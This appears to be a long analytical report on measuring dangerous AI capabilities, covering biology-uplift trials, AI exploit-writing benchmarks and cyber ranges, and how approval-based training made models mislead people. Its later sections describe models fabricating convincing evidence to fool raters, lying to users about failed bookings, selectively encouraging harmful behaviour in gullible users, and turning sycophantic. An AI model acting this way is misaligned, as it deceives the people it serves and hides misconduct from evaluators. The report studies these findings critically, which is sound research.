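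Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's mean would have been about 1.1. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons.

The trial can't support so broad a conclusion. It had no group working without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but could not measure what either added to an internet search. It was also too small to rule out a substantial risk. If one novice in five could write a strong plan with Beam, a group of ten would still include no such person about 11% of the time. Reflection treats the score of 56 as an outlier that makes the average hard to interpret, but for someone worried about attacks it might be the most important result, since an attack may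 need only one unusually capable person. Beam's greater tendency to refuse may also explain some of the difference between the models, in which case people using a version retrained to refuse less might do better.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had been short, or had ten participants or fewer. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The judges did not know who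 had used a model.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models ran from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and they later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

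The intermediate results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body), 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached that step. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped modestly, but not enough for many people to reach the final step.

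### Why high scores and low uplift can both be right

Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details needed for an answer. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise when the model's advice is mistaken. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a picture of a failing experiment might have helped. Heavier use did not predict success in cell culture.

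Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos let participants watch someone handle cells without contaminating them, a technique that a written protocol may not convey. Over the eight weeks, participants who used the models lost confidence in them, while those in the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

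The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with access to models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. A model can therefore score well on average and still leave a novice stuck at one step.

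Researchers can separate the difficulty of using a model from the difficulty of laboratory work by having novices answer the benchmark questions with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses this design with 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific training and programming experience, all new to biology. Its eight benchmarks include the virology and pathogen tests. If novices with a model score far below the model alone, they are failing to draw out or recognise good answers. If they match the model's score but fail in the laboratory, a lack of hands-on skill is the more likely obstacle.

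The large laboratory trial is already partly out of date because it used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools and more practised users could all change the result. The participants were also novices. A trained biologist could catch more of a model's errors and ask better questions, and so might gain more from the same model.

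### What an evaluator should have tested

For MegaSyn, an evaluator could have tested the reversal on a harmless property. If the generator can be set to produce molecules that dissolve well in fat and also ones that dissolve poorly, it can probably be set to favor toxicity as readily as to avoid it. The evaluator could then check the toxicity predictor against existing measurements of highly toxic molecules. Neither test would create a list of new poisons, which is an advantage because Ekins has since asked whether the original experiment should have been done at all. The evaluator should also have asked who could change the scoring, because access to a fixed drug-design service is much less risky than access to the code.

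When a genome or protein model has been trained with some data excluded, evaluators should test the version to be released, probe its internal activity, and test it again after further training on the excluded data. They should use the largest model that will be released, because small models lose less from filtering and could mislead evaluators about its effect. Before releasing a protein design tool, developers should test whether its designs get past current DNA screening, and should involve the screening companies so that they can fix any weakness.

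Beam needed biology and chemistry tests even though it was described as "built for coding." The tests needed to let the model reason, and the evaluator should have repeated them with refusals removed because the weights were going to be public. The uplift trial needed a group with only internet access, and some participants with laboratory training or long experience using models.

The trial also needed a task on which more people could make progress. If 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% succeed with its help, a trial needs roughly 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few developers will run a trial that large for each release. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, can reveal a difference with fewer people, but someone still has to judge whether reaching a later step brings a novice meaningfully closer to doing harm.

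## Computer security: exploit writing as a by-product of better coding

### Finding a flaw and using it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner did not intend, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. An attacker may find a vulnerability just by noticing that a program crashes on some odd input. Writing the exploit is usually harder, because the attacker has to turn that crash into control over what the program does next. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any code they like inside the program.

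Claude Mythos Preview did not always turn the flaws it found into exploits. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw it found in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. Automated tests and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years, but the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart on a shared machine, but failed to write an exploit for it. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, it found a 27-year-old flaw for which the attack consisted of crashing machines over the network.

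A maintainer can find and repair a flaw without exploiting it, but an attacker has to both find and exploit it. Reporting a single "cyber" score for a model therefore hides how well it can exploit flaws, the skill that matters most for misuse.

Anthropic's search for new flaws used a simple scaffold. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and prioritized files the model had rated likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in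 advance which run would succeed.

Having a model search for unknown flaws ensures that it can't have memorised the answer. These searches also required little from the user. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. In computer security the model can carry out the steps itself, whereas the novices in the large biology trial had to do each laboratory step themselves, and many got stuck.

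### From crashes to working exploits

Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously tests open-source programs with random inputs. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in these programs, and grades the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale of severity. The top tier is complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes on the lowest tier, about 100 on the second and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the lowest two tiers, at least twice as many as either earlier model. The larger change was in severity, since Mythos Preview reached the top tier on ten targets and neither earlier model got past the third tier.

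The change was even sharper in a test on the Firefox web browser. Anthropic gave each model crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, sorted into 50 categories, and asked for an exploit that could copy a secret file. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of this part of the Mythos Preview system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), each model made 250 attempts, five per category. Opus 4.6 wrote a complete exploit in 0.8% of attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 72.4%.

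But those successes came from very few flaws. According to *Section 3* of the same summary, the rate fell to 4.4% once Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs. A model could survey the crashes and choose which one to develop, so one just good enough to recognise and exploit those two bugs could succeed from almost any starting point. The rise from 0.8% to 72.4% therefore exaggerates how many more flaws Mythos Preview could exploit. The test also left out the browser's outer defences.

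Two academic benchmarks that appeared in the following weeks covered many more flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes both and gives Mythos Preview's results.

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests models on 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, so it does not have to find the flaw. It has up to 300 turns to write an exploit with V8's own defences switched on. A program checks for 16 abilities on the way to arbitrary code execution, and reruns the exploit under changed conditions so that a lucky or copied answer will not pass. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41, and no other model did so on any of them with the same scaffold.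 One other entry on the public scoreboard, which used a proprietary scaffold, did so on two.

To exploit one flaw, Mythos Preview used a plan that Lee had discussed privately with the person who had written an existing exploit. The two had dismissed the plan as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique, so the model is unlikely to have copied it.

ExploitGym is larger and less selective, with 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. A model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret, with some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, which is the better measure of whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been given. Models sometimes got in through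 a different flaw. Including those successes raises the totals to 226 and 36, which is the better measure of whether a model can break in.

The 157 successes are about 17% of the tasks, but that percentage understates the result because some of the flaws can't lead to arbitrary code execution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws can. If 65% can, about 584 of the tasks are possible, and Mythos Preview solved 27% of those.

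Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks and had an interest in justifying its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. It gave the ExploitBench transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

### Attacks on whole networks

An attack on an organisation takes more than one exploit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports its first tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to find its way from one machine to another. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

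With ten attempts, a success rate of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts. The ranges were also easier than real networks because they had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

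OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder reported that it also did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the institute's separate expert-level tasks. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview had never been exceptional, but evaluators had tested two checkpoints under that name. An early one was close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic released to its partners in April was considerably stronger. In the institute's first tests, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. The April checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, when no other model had completed it. A test result for a model still in development means little unless the checkpoint is recorded with it.

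### Seven months ahead of trend, at exploiting

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined public results from about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. The April checkpoint was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Older tests had hidden some of the difference between the two models because both scored close to the maximum.

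The lower end of the interval is well above zero, so Mythos Preview was very probably a real jump in exploit writing. The size of the jump is much less certain, because the estimate depends heavily on a few new tests. Most of the gain came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the institute's ranges and a test that Anthropic had helped to create.

Epoch AI found the evidence on finding vulnerabilities harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Those organisations were using Mythos Preview to search their own software, but they were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme that gave them access, promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. An older model with the same budget might have found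 many of the same flaws.

The maintainers of curl, a code library that many programs use to transfer data, gave Mythos Preview a difficult test. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and other AI tools had reportedly scanned it already. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. But curl may have had few flaws left for any tool to find, in which case the result is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview compares with older models on ordinary software.

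The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. But recognising a flaw that someone has already located may be much easier than finding it among thousands of files, so this is weak evidence that the small models could have found the flaws themselves.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test partly avoids the spending problem, because every model had one run at each entry point. Mythos Preview still caused at least twice as many crashes. Runs may cost more with one model than another, and not every crash is a security flaw, but the result suggests that some of the gain in finding flaws was real. Epoch AI thinks the clearest improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Writing an exploit is one way to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, so a model that gets better at exploiting flaws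 can also produce reports that are more useful to defenders.

### Spillover or direct training

Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this ability, and elsewhere the company called the model's strength in security "a direct result" of its broader ability with software. After testing GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute similarly saw that model as part of a trend in which such skills emerge from general improvements in autonomy and programming.

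The word "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training. Fixing security flaws is a normal part of software work, so a large collection of coding tasks might include many that require a model to reproduce a flaw before repairing it. A company could give a model plenty of this practice without intending to teach it to attack.

Soon after the announcement, an outside AI researcher argued that Anthropic had probably also used reinforcement learning directly on cyberattack tasks. The researcher had no inside information and called the argument highly speculative. Part of the argument was that such tasks suit reinforcement learning well. A program can easily check whether an attack worked, there is an enormous amount of open-source software to practise on, and Anthropic already had the isolated environments it used for training on code. It had also built many security tests that it could have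 turned into training tasks.

The other part of the argument is that Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things. Sharp rises in one skill have usually followed targeted training, as they did in competition mathematics.

This second part is weaker than it looks, because an exploit takes many steps and modest gains at each one can produce a sudden jump in complete exploits. In the Firefox test, an extreme case, learning to exploit two bugs was enough to raise the score above 70%. The first part shows that direct training would have been practical. Some developers, including the makers of MiMo-V2.6, openly train their models this way, but that is not evidence that Anthropic did.

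GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question either. Two companies reached similar levels within weeks of each other, which one would expect if general progress produces the skill, but also if both companies had started training on attacks.

Better evidence came in July with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided" training this model and the earlier Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The results and comparisons are in Anthropic's Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), which also covers Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview.

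| Test | Opus 4.8 (May) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 (June) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it took complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

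The OSS-Fuzz figures come from a smaller set of about 830 entry points with known crashing inputs, so they can't be compared with those from April.

Opus 5 wrote six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 and about fifty times as many on ExploitBench. Anthropic says that neither model's training included cyber tasks. If that is accurate, spillover can be very large, and a model can make a jump roughly like Mythos Preview's without direct training.

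The comparison with Mythos 5, however, suggests that exploit writing doesn't simply follow from coding ability. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and was about as good at ordinary programming. On one coding benchmark, it came within 0.5% of the best score of Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Yet Opus 5 wrote far fewer Firefox exploits than Mythos 5 and took complete control of far fewer OSS-Fuzz targets.

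Direct training on cyber tasks could explain Mythos 5's results in that gap, but the models may differ in other ways. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, so it may be a smaller model. Exploit writing may also draw on abilities that coding benchmarks don't measure well. Anthropic did not say in its announcement of Opus 5 whether it had trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks.

The AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a newer range with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. Much of the work on these ranges is exploiting outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords over a long sequence of steps, and general persistence and competence seem to be enough for that.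 The Mythos models are ahead mainly in writing exploits for difficult flaws, the skill that training on attacks would be most likely to improve.

Another reason for caution about Opus 5 is that Anthropic trained it partly on synthetic data generated by other models. If a model with strong security skills wrote some of that data, Opus 5 could have picked up useful habits from it even though none of its tasks concerned attacks.

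The evidence now supports part of Anthropic's account, namely that general improvement can make a model much better at writing exploits. It does not establish that general improvement was the only cause of Mythos Preview's gains. Even with that question open, the Opus results are reason enough for developers to run security tests after any large improvement in coding.

### An attempt to hold back one skill

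A week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could use. The company said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without affecting other skills. It also used the release to test safeguards it would need before offering a model like Mythos Preview more widely.

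The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 was much better at coding than Opus 4.6, and that its score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Anthropic reported scores of 73.8% for Opus 4.6, 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 therefore improved at coding but not at this security task, as one would hope if the attempt had worked.

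The drop of 0.7 points is about 11 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The lack of a rise does need explaining, and the test may be part of the reason. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym was close to its effective limit, because the instructions do not make clear that a model must use the flaw it has been given. A model that crashes the program through some other flaw gets no credit. CyberGym also stops at the crash, so it does not measure whether a model with a flat score got better at writing exploits.

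Another test suggests the reduction was incomplete at best. Cheng and colleagues asked Anthropic's models to steal, in simulation, from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Each model had eight attempts at each contract. Real attackers had robbed all 12 after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract, for a total of $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. On one contract, Opus 4.7 was the only other model to succeed, so it could carry out at least one kind of attack that its predecessors could not.

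None of these comparisons can measure what the attempt achieved, because none includes a version of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the reduction. Opus 4.6 is a poor substitute because it differs in many other ways. The reduction lowered the CyberGym score by about seven points if ordinary training would have raised it to 80%, but had no effect on the score if it would have stayed at 73% anyway.

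For Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the simpler approach of leaving cyber tasks out of the training. Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 68.8% of its Firefox attempts, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. It wrote complete exploits in 8.8%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72.4% for Mythos Preview. Two months after this comparison in May, with the same policy in place, Opus 5 wrote complete exploits in 52.4% of its attempts. Leaving out cyber tasks may have delayed the ability but did not prevent it, although the May results alone could have suggested that it was enough to keep exploit writing rare.

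### The models of late 2026

Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports complete exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox attempts and in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench. The ExploitBench result is much stronger than Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41, although both are a little over half. Mythos Preview had six runs at each flaw, and a flaw counted if any run succeeded, whereas Mythos 5.1's figure is the share of all its runs that succeeded.

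On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 took complete control of 17 targets, up from 13 for Mythos 5. It caused a crash on 78.7% of targets, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. These similar scores suggest that the crash measure may be close to its limit. If so, it can no longer show whether models are getting better at finding flaws. Scores on the Firefox test also have almost no room to rise. Anthropic reported a further improvement in finding vulnerabilities when it released Mythos 5.2 in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

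Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two categories of cyber risk. A model in that category gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but needs human input to carry out a large operation. A model in the higher category can run whole operations by itself and develop new offensive methods. The company said Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to the higher category, though it had not yet seen the model develop new offensive methods.

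In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By November, anyone could use a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, in a restricted form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards for security and biology. Organisations that do security work can apply for access to Mythos.

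This arrangement can mislead outside evaluators. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1's safeguards sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and they flagged requests in every security test. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. An outsider who tested Fable 5.1 in the ordinary way would have recorded the scores of an older and much weaker model. Those scores would be a fair guide to what most users could do while the safeguards held, but not to what an attacker could do by getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights.

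## Persuasion and deception: what training for approval also teaches

No program can reliably check whether an essay or advice is good, so developers train models partly on people's opinions of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a set of answers, often by picking the better of two. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also use feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat window.

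Training for approval can reward a model for seeming right when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones, which makes 62.5% overall. If the wrong answers become convincing enough that raters approve 70% of them, overall approval rises to 75%, though the model is no more accurate. To reach 75% through accuracy alone, it would have to answer about 86% of the questions correctly. On hard questions, learning to argue better for wrong answers may be much easier than becoming that accurate.

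Citations have the same weakness. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that the people and programs collecting preferences usually skip this laborious step.

### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models of about 7 billion weights each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. They tried two reward models for the first, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the second for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study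 had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

They then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced the work before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Wrong work accepted, before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after RLHF |
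| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely improved. In the worst case, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but afterwards its inventions were more plausible and its arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed every test the judges wrote.

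The researchers rewarded the model for winning people's approval, and as a side effect its wrong answers fooled more people. This looks like a gain in skill, but nobody asked the earlier checkpoints to be as convincing as possible, so the model may already have had some of that skill.

The question-answering evidence is weaker than it first looked. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens down to a few hundred. They estimated that at least 86% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model could seldom learn to answer correctly. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only score how good an argument sounded.

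Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy returned to near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone did not explain the original pattern. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two settings.

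The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies shorten texts in this way and that people with little time cannot check long sources either. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of what happens when neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth, but it supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect less well. The programming result holds up better, because the code shortened only about a third of the problems and the critics themselves would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect.

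### When the person talking gives the reward

When users rate their own conversations, a model can learn what pleases different kinds of people. Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, so the conversation contains no information about the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on user ratings, with other language models simulating the users. They trained a model with 8 billion weights over repeated rounds of conversation, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and retraining.

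Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed travel bookings had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged people who wanted to do something harmful, such as misusing drugs. At first, every simulated user rewarded this. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward it, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

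An evaluator who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. Even if the model behaved badly with every susceptible user, only about 2% of its replies overall would be harmful. Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking.

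The model was trained for user approval and learned to manipulate users as a side effect. Training probably changed its propensity more than its ability, because the original model could already write an encouraging message. Recognising a susceptible user is also an ability, but the experiment doesn't show whether training created it or just made the model more likely to use it. Williams and colleagues also chose what their simulated users rewarded, so the results are weak evidence of how often real users would teach a model to manipulate them.

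Training on real users' feedback has produced milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, then testing three versions on at least a million prompts each. The versions that gave these reactions more weight received more of them, but the most heavily optimised version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, possibly because people react warmly to a goodbye.

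In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

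This was a change in propensity on a very large scale. User approval was part of both the training reward and the evidence for releasing the model, and a trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect that it has become sycophantic.

### Models tuned to win customers, votes and attention

Some companies will want models that persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion weights, Qwen and Llama, to write product pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and they trained each model on the winners. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons for choosing. Another model then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the share it flagged before and after training with the second method.

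| Flagged content | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make some of these changes sound larger than they are. Their "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a test of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is about 32 more posts, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But Llama produced less disinformation on the same task, even as its posts became more popular, so competing for attention does not always make a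 model less truthful.

This experiment trained models to persuade, and deception increased as a side effect. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, which confirms part of the gain in persuasion. The increase in false claims is better evidence of a changed propensity than of a new ability, because inventing a product's material takes no special skill and both models sometimes made false claims before training.

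### What makes a model more persuasive

To measure persuasion, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some people to talk with a model instructed to argue for the statement, and others to a control group that doesn't. Then everyone rates the statement again. If the final average rating is 58 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 points. The control group accounts for changes in people's answers that have other causes.

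In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

| What changed | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of claims that were accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
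| Ten times more computing in pretraining | +1.6 points | Rose with size when later training was the same |
| Reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for one version of GPT-4o |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

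Telling the models about the person they were addressing added only 0.4 points on average. In another test, a small Llama model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and a reward model chose one. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers describe this as post-training, but it left the small model's weights unchanged, so the model could already write the more persuasive replies.

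The reward model, the fine-tuning and the prompt were all aimed at persuasion, so the change to GPT-4o is the best candidate for a side effect. OpenAI has described its major updates to that model as focusing on personality and helpfulness, though the researchers could not see what had changed in this one. Both versions were instructed to persuade, so the 3.5-point gain looks like an increase in capability. The loss of accuracy may be a change in propensity, since the newer version may have been able to check its claims more carefully than it did.

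False claims did not seem to cause the gains. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better, and conditions that led models to make more claims often increased their mistakes too.

### Current models against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that making many claims quickly is an advantage. Its four experiments compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people. One group was 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still beat them by 4.6 points.

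The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had since practised against the AI. Ordinary customers want a model to be knowledgeable and to write quickly and fluently. If these qualities account for most of the models' advantage, a model can become more persuasive without any training in persuasion.

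Comparisons between models give mixed support to that idea. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between general capability and success at persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, however, larger models were reliably more persuasive only when the researchers had given them all the same later training. Size was a weak predictor of persuasiveness among companies' finished models.

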